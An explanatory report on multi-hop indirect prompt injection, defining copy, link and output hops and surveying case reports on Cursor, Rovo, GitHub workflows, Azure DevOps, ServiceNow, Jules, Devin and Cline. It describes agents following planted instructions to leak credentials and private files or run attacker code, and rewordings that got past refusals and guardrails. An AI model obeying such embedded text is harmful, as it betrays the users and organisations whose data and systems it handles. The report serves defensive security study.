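# Multi-hop indirect prompt injection through links, tickets, package documentation and dependency bots

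## What a multi-hop injection is

In a multi-hop indirect prompt injection, an attacker's text passes through one or more other systems, documents or agents before it affects what an AI agent does. An agent here is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or sending messages. Agents read emails, web pages, bug reports and other text that their users did not write, and an attacker can place instructions in any of it. If those instructions first pass through an intermediary, such as a help desk that turns emails into tickets, the agent may read them in a system that the agent's owner trusts, with little sign that an outsider wrote them.

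### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) describes an agent as a language model, a system prompt defining its role, a set of tools, and ordinary program code that carries requests and results between the model and the tools. Some tools retrieve data and others act on the world. In an email assistant, reading the address book is a trusted retrieval because the email program controls that data. Reading incoming mail is an untrusted retrieval because strangers write it. Sending and deleting mail are actions. The model decides the order of these steps from the user's request and whatever it reads along the way, rather than following a sequence fixed by a programmer, so retrieved text can change the next step even when nobody intends it to.

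All of this material reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. Developers use role tags to label parts of the sequence as the user's message, a tool's output, and so on. They also intend some roles to have more authority than others. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) summarises several vendors' documents as giving full authority to the platform's system prompt, medium authority to the user's message, and none to tool outputs, retrieved documents, web pages and messages from subordinate agents. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) says that tool outputs "should inform but not command".

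The tags do not enforce that ranking. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts language models with databases. A database programmer can use a parameterised query, which guarantees that the engine never interprets a customer's input as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because they only predict the next token from the text so far.

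Ye and colleagues tested how models internally distinguish between roles. They wrapped identical web text in different role tags and trained simple classifiers to recover the tag from the model's internal activations, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening. With correct tags, the passages of the model's own reasoning scored on average 85% as "reasoning". They scored 83% with every tag removed and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as user text, which showed that their style outweighed their tags. That case study used a single open-weight model, though the researchers report similar results on others. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with the confusion between roles that the classifiers measured, from 2% where it was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

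Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing instructions in material the agent reads, rather than in what its user types. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept when companies were first connecting chatbots to search engines and email. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that retrieval "blurs the line between *data* and *instructions*", and they demonstrated attacks on systems including Microsoft's Bing Chat. They also anticipated the multi-hop version, noting that a short injection could make the model fetch a longer one from another source, and that an email assistant that reads and sends mail could spread an injection to new victims.

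More recently, *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defined indirect injection in terms of authority. An injection occurs when outside content gains influence over an agent even though its source has "no legitimate authority to direct the system". Applying this definition requires knowing the source, which becomes harder to establish with each additional step between the attacker and the agent.

### Three kinds of hop

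A hop is one step in which text, or its influence, passes from one system, document or agent to the next. There are three kinds, with working labels here because the research literature has no settled terms for them. In a copy hop, one system copies text into another before the agent reads it. In a link hop, the agent opens a document because an earlier one pointed to it. In an output hop, what a misled agent writes becomes trusted input for another system, agent or person.

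Consider an invented and harmless case. A customer of a bicycle shop is waiting for a pair of wheels and emails the support address, asking the shop to handle the order under the terms on a linked web page. The shop's help desk software turns the email into a ticket, which is a copy hop. The customer wrote every word of the request, but the ticket names the help desk as its creator and sits in a list beside tickets that employees opened themselves. (Text made a similar move in a documented case involving the support desk Zendesk and the issue tracker Jira.)

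An employee now asks the shop's agent to deal with the ticket, and the agent makes a link hop by opening the linked page. The customer wrote this page too, and included a statement that orders under its terms ship before all others. The page's authorship is less obvious, though. A person might notice the unfamiliar web address, but the agent reaches the page through a company record and receives it as the result of its own tool call, so it could mistake the terms for something the shop had agreed to. The customer can also edit the page later, so checking the ticket when it arrives does not guarantee what the agent will eventually read.

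Finally, the agent sends a summary to a colleague in dispatch, with a note that the order has priority. This is an output hop. The colleague sees a message from the support team, although the agent wrote it and the customer supplied its substance. The only damage here is that one customer has jumped the queue, but a more serious request could take the same route.

Laundering is the loss of the mark of a text's origin when untrusted text passes through a trusted intermediary. The ticket system laundered the text by replacing the sender's name with its own, and the agent did so by leaving the web address out of the summary. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) uses the phrase "boundary laundering" for a failure in a multi-agent system. A coordinating program asks one agent for the full raw text of two websites, then includes that text in the task it gives to another agent, which handles Slack messages.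 The Slack agent therefore receives the untrusted website text in the same place as its instructions.

A single tool can obscure where text came from, even without a handoff between systems. Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh (2026) note in *PIPES* that a browser tool may flatten an article, its advertisements and its readers' comments into one sequence, leaving the agent to guess who wrote which part.

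### Counting untrusted hops

Untrusted hop depth is the length of the longest chain of consecutive untrusted retrievals that fed a value the agent is about to use. The measure comes from Agent-Sentry, a defence that records where each value in an agent's tool calls came from. A value has depth 0 if a trusted source supplied it. If an untrusted retrieval supplied it, its depth is 1 plus the greatest depth among the inputs the agent gave that retrieval. When a value has several sources, the largest result counts. Sequeira and Iqbal call a depth of 2 or more the "laundered injection signature".

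In the bicycle shop, the value in question is the text of the message to dispatch. The text came from the web page, an untrusted retrieval, which adds 1 to the depth. The agent took the page's address from the ticket, which adds another 1 if the shop classes ticket reading as untrusted. The ticket number came from the employee's own request and adds 0. With both retrievals untrusted, the depth is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, which is enough to match the signature.

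The customer's text makes three hops, but the measured depth can be 2, 1 or 0, depending on which sources count as untrusted and which agent's run is recorded. If the shop treats its ticket system as trusted, as many companies plausibly would, the walk ends at the ticket, the depth falls to 1 and the signature disappears, although the text took the same path. The copy hop from email to ticket isn't counted in either case, because it happened before the agent started work and the record covers only tool calls within one run. The output hop has a similar effect. If the colleague in dispatch also uses an agent, that agent's record begins with the support team's message, and a value from that message has depth 1 if internal messages count as untrusted and 0 if they don't.

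Another weakness of the record is that the agent reports the sources of its own values. Sequeira and Iqbal check these reports by comparing each value with the raw text of earlier untrusted retrievals. A verbatim comparison would catch a copied account number more easily than it would a paraphrased summary.

### The confused deputy

The attacker, here a customer, works through the agent because the agent, or the colleague who relies on it, can reorder the shop's dispatch queue and the customer cannot. Security engineers call a program in the agent's position a confused deputy, meaning a trusted party that someone induces to use its powers on another's behalf.

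The term "confused deputy" is older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, because it kept usage statistics there. It also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write there. In Hardy's account the compiler "serves two masters", with some authority from each and no means of keeping the two apart. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. To send output to the billing file, the user would have needed to supply a token for it, which the user didn't have.

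Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SudoBench*, found the same arrangement in current software when they traced the code of four runtimes related to OpenClaw, an open-source system that connects agents to chat channels and tools. None of the four gives the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of what that user may do. Once a message is admitted, the user's instruction and an instruction inside a document both reach the model as plain text. Although Hardy's compiler could be fixed, David C considers language models "inherently confusable", meaning that designers can reduce the risk and limit the damage but cannot remove the fault.

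### Nine ways in which injections differ

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers wrongly treat prompt injection as a single type of attack. Its taxonomy classifies the injected instruction together with the user's task and the system that processes it, because the same sentence can be an attack in one setting and a legitimate request in another. The taxonomy has nine dimensions with two categories each.

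| Dimension | What it records | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Trust status of the source under the system's policy | Untrusted / trusted |
| Fragmentation | Whether one input holds the whole attack | Single-payload / multi-payload |
| Presentation visibility | Whether the user's view displays the text | Visible / hidden |
| Instruction interpretability | Whether a reader understands it without decoding | Direct / transformation required |
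| Conditionality | Whether it waits for a stated condition | Unconditional / conditional |
| Agent state modification | Whether it aims to change memory or settings | Non-modifying / modifying |
| Topic relation | Whether it concerns the subject of the user's task | Off-topic / on-topic |
| Intended effect | Whether it changes the choice of actions or only their content | Tool selection / content only |
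| Original-task completion | Whether it leaves the user's task intact | Disrupting / preserving |

Source label and fragmentation are most directly relevant to hops. The source label is the trust level that the system's policy assigns, which may not reflect who wrote the text. For example, an email from outside the company might be labelled untrusted, and the same words from an employee trusted. An attacker who can poison a trusted resource can therefore get the same instruction labelled as trusted, as happens when a copy hop puts it in a trusted ticket system. Chang and colleagues add that a trusted label does not authorise every instruction the source contains. The user's task and the system's policy still limit which instructions are authorised.

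Fragmentation depends on how many attacker-controlled inputs, or payloads, the attack needs, not on how many steps the agent takes. A web page that sets out a long series of actions is still one payload. A linked document counts as a second payload when it supplies a missing part of the attack, even if the agent fetches it without further action by the attacker. The bicycle shop example meets this test because the email only identifies an order, and the special treatment is described only on the page. A filter that inspects the two separately could reasonably pass both, since neither contains the full request. To catch the attack, a defence has to keep a record of earlier material and connect it with material from other sources.

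However, fragmentation does not measure the number of hops, because a complete instruction can pass through three ticket systems and remain a single payload. The taxonomy has no dimension for propagation, though Chang and colleagues mention it as a possible extension for multi-agent systems.

They used the taxonomy to check what nine existing benchmarks cover. Its nine dimensions form 36 pairs, each with four combinations of categories, for a total of 144. The benchmarks left 19 of these (13.2%) untested. Most of the gaps are among the 36 combinations made up only of less common categories, such as hidden, conditional and multi-payload attacks, where 15 (41.7%) were untested. Two of the benchmarks, AgentDojo and IPIArena, are also less useful for studying hops because they do not specify whether the injected content comes from a trusted source. Their results therefore cannot show how differently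 an agent treats a poisoned ticket and a stranger's email.

A small experiment suggests that the gaps matter. GPT-5.6-Luna resisted all 40 attacks that the team drew from AgentDojo, but 17.5% succeeded after the team rewrote them as conditional attacks that stayed on the user's topic and altered only the content of an action. Forty cases and one model are too few to give a reliable rate for other systems.

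### Believing a text and acting on its orders

An agent should decide separately whether to believe any text that reaches it and whether that text may direct its actions. The dispatch colleague could visit the linked page and confirm that it contains the promise of priority, but a customer's page would still have no authority to set the shop's dispatch order.

Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that false or misleading information can manipulate an agent without any injected instruction, and that defences which search for hidden commands will miss such attacks. Kariyappa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to order from the highest-rated restaurant, where each merchant controls the descriptive tags on its own listing. If a merchant writes an instruction to the agent in its tags, a guardrail detects it and blocks the purchase. If the merchant instead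 writes a false rating of 4.9, the agent chooses that restaurant and the guardrail allows the purchase because it appears to match the user's request. They hold that a merchant's tags should not establish the platform's ratings even when the number is true, so a source can lack authority over facts as well as instructions.

A user can also delegate the right to direct an agent's actions. In an example from *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026), a user tells an agent to follow a recipe. The recipe's instructions then carry authority, but only within the scope of that request. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the related point that evidence can be relevant to a decision without being authorised to determine it. They held a proposition fixed in 450 tasks and changed only the authority of its source.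 The change altered the model's action in at most 5.4% of cases. This may mean that models largely disregard the source, but the figure would also be low if a model ignored the proposition whatever its source.

The distinction is sharper with several agents, because passing on an approval is different from having the right to give one. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a $100 expense claim in which a relay agent forwards an approval that it could not itself have signed. In one of the paper's studies, an authenticated delegation raised two models' willingness to take the protected action by 33 to 42 percentage points when the claim was false. Willingness rose by similar amounts when the claim was true, so the models relied more on the message but were no better at judging it.

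Siu and colleagues tested whether models can judge authority when given the necessary facts. They built 135 pairs of scenarios with the same user request and one changed fact, such as whether the runtime had verified a document's author or whether the session permitted the action. A model passed a pair only if it acted in the permitted case and refrained in the other. Without the facts, ten models passed 5.8% of pairs on average. With a verified source label on each document and a list of permitted actions, they passed 49%. Many of the remaining failures were refusals of legitimate requests. Even an idealised check that blocked every unauthorised call would have raised the score only to 63%, because it could not make a model carry out a permitted action it had declined.

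## Case reports from ticket and issue trackers

Ticket and issue trackers collect text from many people, often including strangers, and show it to whoever will act on it. When that reader is an agent, an attacker can use the tracker for indirect prompt injection. Since 2025, security researchers have published demonstrations in which an agent read a ticket, an issue or a proposed code change and then followed instructions planted in it. The attacker's text passes through several systems in some of these cases and none in others, though commentators often group them together.

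The counts below include copy, link and output hops, but not the agent's own reading of the text, which is part of every indirect injection. If an agent reads an issue where the attacker posted it, the case has a single inbound step and is not a multi-hop injection, even though people often cite it alongside longer ones.

### From a support email to a code editor

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent that can search files, run commands and make web requests. Developers can connect it to Jira through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving agents access to outside tools and data, and then ask it to summarise or resolve their tickets. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, a 2025 report from a security company's research group, notes that developers do not write all of those tickets. Many companies automatically sync support tickets from Zendesk into Jira, so anyone who can email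 the support address can put text in front of the agent.

The email goes through two copy hops, first into a Zendesk ticket and then into a Jira ticket. By the time Cursor reads it, it is an item in the company's own work queue. Untrusted hop depth would still be at most 1, because it does not count these earlier copies. Zenity Labs described the two hops but did not test them, since its experiments began with a ticket already in Jira.

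In the first experiment, the researcher tried to extract secrets from the code repository. Cursor was in auto-run mode, so it made tool calls without asking the developer to approve each one. It refused an explicit request for keys, writing in its visible reasoning that it should not expose sensitive data. When the researcher reworded the ticket, Cursor found a login token in the repository and passed it on.

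In the second experiment, the researcher put dummy cloud credentials in a file outside the repository and targeted that file. Cursor rejected several attempts before one worked, and a setting called External-File Protection did not stop it from reading the file. The researcher kept auto-run off at the last step as a precaution, so Cursor was ready to send the credentials but needed a person's approval. Zenity Labs named two ways to send the data out, a web request and a comment on the ticket. If the synchronisation runs in both directions, a comment could travel back to Zendesk and perhaps to the person who sent the email.

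Zenity Labs reported the issue to Cursor's team on 27 June. Three days later the team replied that it was "a known issue" and announced no change to the product. The team advised users to review each MCP server before installing it, use only servers that access trusted content, and list sensitive files in an exclusion file. Zenity Labs regards the exclusion file as a best-effort measure.

The advice about trusted content is hard to apply to this case. A company that reviewed its Jira connection would see its own ticket system, but not that another product copies strangers' emails into it. The reviewer would have to trace every system that writes to Jira, as Zenity Labs recommends. The report describes no use of the technique outside the researcher's own tests.

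### Atlassian Rovo

Rovo, an assistant from Jira's maker Atlassian, searches Jira, the company wiki Confluence and other connected services on a user's behalf. The security firm PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on it in *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published on 5 August 2026. In the demonstration, a user uploads a document found online, which the attacker wrote, and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Hidden text in the document leads Rovo to gather tickets and wiki pages, attach their contents to a web address that the attacker controls, and open that address. The attacker then reads the data in the website's logs. A user who reopens the chat later sees suggestions about tickets and no trace of the transfer.

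This is a single-step injection, because the user gives the file directly to Rovo. PromptArmor demonstrated the attack only with an uploaded file, but named support tickets as another possible source and said the attack does not depend on how the text arrives. That seems plausible, since Rovo routinely reads tickets. A ticket created from an email would add a copy hop.

Rovo could access anything the signed-in user could, including data in connected services. In PromptArmor's test, turning off web search in the administrator settings made no difference, because a separate tool for opening web addresses stayed available and nothing checked whether the agent had composed an address itself. The Hacker News (2026) cautioned that this part of the finding rests on PromptArmor's account alone. It also considered the firm's label "zero-click" too strong, since the victim still has to expose Rovo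 to the poisoned file and make a request; the narrower claim is that no one has to approve the transfer.

PromptArmor notified Atlassian on 23 May 2026, and Atlassian replied two days later with thanks and a case number. PromptArmor followed up in June and July, heard nothing more, and published its findings while Rovo was still vulnerable. The Hacker News could not confirm a fix as of 8 August.

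Varonis' *RovoBlast* describes a second Rovo flaw that is easy to confuse with the first. When a signed-in user clicked a link, it loaded an attacker's instructions into the chat as though the user had typed them, with no chain of documents involved. Atlassian fixed this flaw on its own servers on 8 July 2026. Reports that Atlassian "fixed the Rovo flaw" are therefore correct about the link but do not show that the file route is closed. PromptArmor still described Rovo as vulnerable nearly a month after the July fix. Neither firm has said whether the fix affected the file route, and neither reported any use against a real organisation.

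### GitLost

GitHub Agentic Workflows let a software project's maintainers describe a chore, such as sorting new issues, in ordinary language and have an agent do it whenever a chosen event occurs. In July 2026, Levi of Noma Labs, Noma Security's research arm, reported in *GitLost* that such an agent could publish the contents of a private repository after reading a public issue.

Levi's issue, opened in a public repository, looked like a routine request from a sales executive. A GitHub automation assigned it, which triggered the workflow, and the agent read the issue's title and body. Anyone who could open an issue in the repository could write that text. The workflow had permission to read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones, and had a tool for posting comments. The agent fetched a README file from a private repository and posted it in a publicly readable comment.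 GitHub's guardrails blocked the plainly worded instruction, but after repeated tests Levi found a small change of wording that got past them.

GitLost has only one inbound step, because the agent read the attacker's text in the issue where it was posted. The automation started the workflow but did not copy the text anywhere. The agent also opened a file that the issue pointed to, but that file belonged to the victim and contained none of the attacker's words. The agent got from a public issue to a private repository because of its read access, not because the attacker's text had travelled further. More than a year before GitLost, Invariant Labs described a similar path through an MCP connection between GitHub and a user's own agent (BeyondMachines, 2025).

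The demonstration was also small. Noma used its own repositories, as Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) notes, and gave the workflow broad permissions. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that the leaked material was one private README and one public one.

GitHub had anticipated prompt injection. When GitHub (2026) announced the public preview in June, it described read-only permissions by default, an isolated container, a firewall and a check on the agent's outputs. Read-only access prevents changes to code but does little to protect confidentiality. The leak required only reading a private file and posting a comment, and Levi's workflow permitted both.

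GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a more relevant control. One setting limits which repositories an agent can see, which could have put the private repository out of reach. Another sets a minimum integrity level, so that the agent might see only content that counts as approved, and this could have hidden the attacker's issue. But an agent that sorts issues from strangers has to see those issues, so for that kind of work the limit on repositories matters more.

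Noma disclosed the problem to GitHub before publishing. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that there was no fix in code and that GitHub had not yet documented the flaw. GitHub then made the product generally available on 28 October (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). The released version keeps read-only defaults and gives write access to separate jobs with their own permissions. These protections do not cover custom jobs or workflows with direct write permission, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), so a project's safety still depends on how its maintainers configure each workflow.

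### Azure DevOps

Two weeks after GitLost, on 21 July 2026, Manifold Security published a similar finding about Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and managing software projects. The attacker needs enough access to one project to open a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. According to Rankiteo's incident record *Microsoft*, the attacker's instructions sit in a hidden comment in the pull request's description. The web interface does not display the comment, but Microsoft's MCP server passes it to any agent that a developer asks to review the change.

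The agent works with that developer's permissions, which may extend to projects and wiki pages closed to the attacker. *Invisible Ink* (2026) describes how Manifold's demonstration used this difference to take data from a restricted project. Here too the text makes a single inbound step, from the pull request to the agent. But a server relays it, so a human reviewer and an agent can receive different text from the same description. Checking the page before calling on the agent therefore does not show a developer what the agent will read.

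The server could already mark text as untrusted, but Underhill (2026) reported in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that Microsoft had applied the marking unevenly. *Invisible Ink* likewise attributes the problem to Microsoft leaving its guardrail off one route. Partial marking could even do harm, because an agent that learns to distrust marked text may assume that unmarked text is safe. Manifold's finding does not show whether this happens.

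Rankiteo lists an acknowledgement from Microsoft's security response centre, but it is unclear from the public record whether a fix followed. The accounts describe a proof of concept rather than an attack on a real organisation.

### ServiceNow agents that recruit one another

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage internal support tickets and other records, and its Now Assist agents can read and update them. In 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that an attacker could use a ticket to make one of these agents enlist a more powerful one.

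Costello created a user who could open tickets but could not read anyone else's, and had that user file a ticket containing instructions that targeted a restricted record. An administrator then used an agent that read and categorised tickets. That agent could not carry out the planted instructions alone, so ServiceNow's orchestration software found another agent that could edit records. The restricted record's contents ended up in the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them. In other tests, Costello used the same approach to send data out by email and to give a user an administrator's role. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on during all of these tests.

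The text reaches the first agent in a single inbound step, then makes an output hop when the first agent's request becomes the second agent's task. Both agents ran with the rights of the administrator who had started the conversation, not those of the person who wrote the ticket, which makes this a confused deputy attack that passes through two deputies. Neither agent needed a fault of its own. A categorising agent that can only read and an editing agent that never sees strangers' tickets might each pass a security review, even though the link between them lets a stranger's ticket influence the editing agent.

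Three settings, all of which ServiceNow had enabled by default, created that link. The underlying language model could discover other agents, agents published to the same channel joined the same team, and teammates could discover published agents. AppOmni said that users often do not realise that the agents have been grouped.

ServiceNow confirmed that it intended these behaviours and clarified its documentation, so a company that wants to block the attack has to change its own settings. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because the cause was not a bug in the AI. The attack works only when the tools run without supervision. Costello recommended that a person supervise any tool that edits records or sends email, and that administrators put agents with different duties in separate teams. AppOmni described controlled tests and no real incidents.

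### Jules and Devin

In August 2025 Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, published a report almost every day on flaws in AI tools. Two of the tools were coding agents that take work from GitHub issues, and in testing them he carried out a copy hop and a link hop in full. These findings are more than a year old and apply to the products as they were then.

A project member can assign an issue to Jules, Google's coding agent, by adding a tag. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* reported that Jules then copies the issue's text directly into its own task. This single copy hop preserves characters that are invisible on screen but readable by Google's Gemini models. Anyone able to write the issue could include such characters. Adding the tag is a kind of approval, but the member may be approving text they cannot fully see.

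Jules could edit the project's code, run programs and reach the internet. In the demonstration, an issue contained a visible request for a trivial comment and a hidden request for an extra function. Jules drew up a plan, which was approved automatically, then added the function and ran the code. The plan included the extra work, so a careful reader could have caught it. Rehberger noted that the models do not always treat invisible text as instructions.

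Rehberger reported the underlying behaviour to Google in February 2024, when the models were less capable, and Google accepted it as a valid bug. A report specifically on Jules followed in May 2025. By 15 August, Jules had left its test phase, and Rehberger could find no mitigation.

Devin, Cognition's coding agent, has its own cloud computer with a browser and a command line. Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* describes an issue that mentions a support tool on an outside website, which the attacker controls. When a user asks Devin to look into the issue, Devin visits the site. This is a link hop, and the attacker's page supplies the next instruction. A second link leads to a program, which Devin downloads and tries to run. The first attempt fails, so Devin changes the file's permissions and tries again, which gives Rehberger, who ran the test, remote control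 of the machine.

Devin also followed some fairly complex instructions written in the issue itself, so the link was not strictly necessary. But Rehberger found the attack "a lot more reliable" once the agent had left GitHub for the attacker's page, where attempts often worked the first time. Rehberger gives no trial counts for either route, so this is an experienced tester's impression, not a measured difference. The link may help because the issue then needs only a plausible pointer, and the page can hold instructions that would look odd in a bug report.

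A companion post, Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means*, covers the secrets Devin could leak. Users store passwords and access tokens with Devin so that it can use other services, and those tokens let an attack reach well beyond the cloud computer. In one test, Devin pasted Jira and Slack tokens into an outside website after investigating a malicious issue. The issue itself contained the instructions, so this was a single-step injection. An attempt to leak data through Slack's link previews failed, apparently because Cognition had disabled previews for Devin's messages. Slack can fetch a preview of any link in a message, which would have sent the data out without a click.

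Rehberger reported the problems to Cognition on 6 April 2025. The company acknowledged them within days but then did not answer questions about a fix for more than 120 days. *Devin Agent Security Risks*, a profile by the security vendor Adversa AI, still describes an agent that by default runs code, browses the web and handles secrets without approval for each action. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) reviewed the first half of the month's reports and suspected that vendors had mostly avoided fixing problems where a fix would make the tool much less useful. This would fit Devin, which people buy to avoid supervising each step.

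### What a demonstration can establish

One working demonstration is enough to prove that a path exists, and in some of these cases the vendor's reply supports the finding. Cursor's team called its problem known, and ServiceNow confirmed that its agents behaved as designed. For GitLost, Levi published the record of the workflow run, which outsiders can inspect. But a demonstration proves only the part of the path that someone tested. The Cursor case is the best-known example of text passing through two trackers, yet the evidence for those two hops is Zenity Labs' description of how companies connect their systems.

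The reports cannot show how often an attack works. Zenity Labs mentions "several" rejected attempts and Levi mentions repeated tests, but neither gives the number of trials needed to calculate a success rate. Researchers also tend to adjust an attack until it works and publish the working version, so failures rarely appear. NVIDIA did report a failure, in which Cursor blocked its attempt to inject a command through a GitHub issue, although the same agent installed a malicious package from a pull request. Two tests of Cursor through an issue or ticket had opposite outcomes, and it is unclear from the reports whether the wording, source, settings or model version made the difference.

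An attack with a low success rate can still be harmful. If each planted ticket had a 2% chance of working, and the chances were independent, 50 tickets would give an attacker about a 64% chance of at least one success. A defender needs to know both the success rate and how many attempts an attacker can make before somebody notices. The case reports give neither figure, and they cannot show how many companies combine the necessary settings, such as an automatic copy from Zendesk to Jira with an agent in auto-run mode.

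Most of the research teams have a commercial interest in the subject, since Zenity, PromptArmor, Noma, Varonis, Manifold and AppOmni all sell security products or services. On 19 November, AppOmni (2025) announced a product to protect ServiceNow's agents. The press covered its finding the same month, and its technical write-up recommends the product. Such an interest may influence which cases a company looks for and how severe it makes them sound, though it does not invalidate a demonstration that others can check. The vendors of the agents have the opposite incentive, and a description such as "intended" or "misconfigured" moves responsibility to the customer.

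None of the accounts above reports an attack on a real victim. Clinejection, which also began with a GitHub issue, is covered with the build pipelines in the next section. The Hacker News noted that the lack of reported attacks in the two Rovo disclosures does not establish that none took place. In the Rovo demonstration, the chat looked normal afterwards, so a victim might have noticed nothing to report. Estimating how often attackers plant prompt injections requires a systematic search of web pages, repositories and messages rather than a collection of individual cases.

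## Case reports from build and release pipelines

A build pipeline is a series of automated steps that turns a project's source code into software people can install. On GitHub, developers often build one with GitHub Actions, a service that starts a temporary computer, called a runner, when a chosen event occurs, such as a code change, a new issue or a scheduled time. The runner follows a file of steps called a workflow. It might download the packages the project depends on, test the code, and upload a finished release to a public registry such as npm, which distributes JavaScript packages. Uploading requires a credential, often a secret token that the maintainers stored with GitHub.

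Popular projects also receive more issues and proposed changes than their maintainers can comfortably read, so some maintainers have added agents that label issues, draft first replies or check changes for security flaws. GitHub Actions is convenient for this because its runner can already fetch the code and post comments. However, many projects also keep their release credentials there, and anyone with an account can write an issue. The security company Aikido found that AI coding tools from several large vendors regularly put untrusted text into these workflows, according to CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you*. Attackers were already interested in pipelines for other reasons, and GitHub's security roadmap (2026) cites a year of incidents in which they targeted the build automation itself as well as the software it produces.

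In most of the tracker cases, a misled agent could harm the organisation that ran it. In a pipeline, an output hop can spread the harm much further, because whatever the agent writes, saves or runs may end up in the next release. Everyone who installs that release then receives whatever the attacker inserted, under the maintainers' name. The attack usually reaches the agent in a single step from a public issue, although dependency bots can add steps.

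### Clinejection: what the researcher demonstrated

Cline is an open-source coding agent that had passed 5 million installations by its makers' count. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Anthropic's Claude Code read and answered new issues. In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan describes finding a flaw in the workflow later that month. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude Code could run commands, edit files and browse the web.

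The workflow copied the issue's title straight into the agent's prompt, which put a stranger's words among the maintainers' instructions. This was a copy hop like the one in Google's Jules. Khan tested it in a copy of the repository, using a personal API key. In every attempt, a suitably worded title made the agent install a package that Khan controlled, though Khan does not say how many attempts there were. Packages can run code as they install, so the model had no chance to inspect that code first.

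Control of that runner alone gave an attacker little. Cline had restricted the workflow's GitHub token, and the only secret the attacker could reach directly was the Claude API key. The larger risk came from the cache of downloaded packages, kept to speed up later runs, which the issue workflow shared with the nightly release workflow. An attacker could leave altered packages there, and the release workflow would load them that night while it held the publishing credentials. GitHub did not let ordinary workflows overwrite cache entries, but an attacker could force out the genuine ones by filling the cache, and a November 2025 change to how GitHub clears full caches had made this much faster.

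This step is an output hop, although the recipient was an ordinary build script rather than another agent. Untrusted hop depth is computed from a record of the agent's tool calls, and that record would end before the harm began.

A token stolen from Cline's experimental nightly build could be used to publish a stable release, even though Cline published nightly and stable releases separately. The two registries for its editor extension issue tokens per publisher rather than per extension, and on npm both versions shared one package name. Cline later told Khan that its production releases had required a maintainer's approval. However, that approval applied to the release workflow, and anyone with the token could bypass the workflow and upload directly to the registry.

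Khan carried out only the first stage, in which the injection led the agent to run code. When Khan published the report, the later stages were a prediction, well supported by Cline's public workflow files and by Khan's experience using the same cache technique against other projects.

### Clinejection: what happened to real users

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach Cline three more times over the next five weeks, but received only a ticket number. Khan published on 9 February. The same day, Cline removed the agent workflows, removed caching from the workflows that handle release credentials, and began replacing those credentials. On 10 February an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they had working Cline tokens for npm and for OpenVSX, one of the extension registries. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every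 publishing token and found no unauthorised release between 21 December and 9 February.

On 17 February at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, someone used an exposed npm token that still worked to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Cline then discovered that it had deleted the wrong token eight days earlier. According to Cline's security advisory (OSV, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7*, 2026), the intruder's only change was an added script that also installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent system. OpenClaw is legitimate software, but these users had not asked for it. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated the bad one at 11:30, about eight hours after it appeared. Cline's editor extensions were unaffected.

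Cline confirmed that the token was stolen and misused, but it is less certain that the thief got it through prompt injection. Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that an unknown actor exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed, and other accounts present the whole chain as fact. Khan is more cautious, calling the issue workflow the most obvious way in but not identifying an issue that delivered the attack. Several nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February failed in a way that suggested someone had tampered with the cache, perhaps using a tool Khan had published.

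The thief is also unlikely to have learned the method from Khan's disclosure, given the dates. The suspicious runs came about a week before it, and Cline removed the issue workflow on the day it was published, so anyone who stole the token by that route had probably done so already. The unauthorised release was still possible eight days after the disclosure because an attempt to revoke the token had failed.

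Many accounts, including grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, also give a figure of about 4,000 victims. The number comes from the security company StepSecurity, which counted roughly 4,000 downloads of the package during the eight hours, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Cline's advisory gives no count of downloads or machines.

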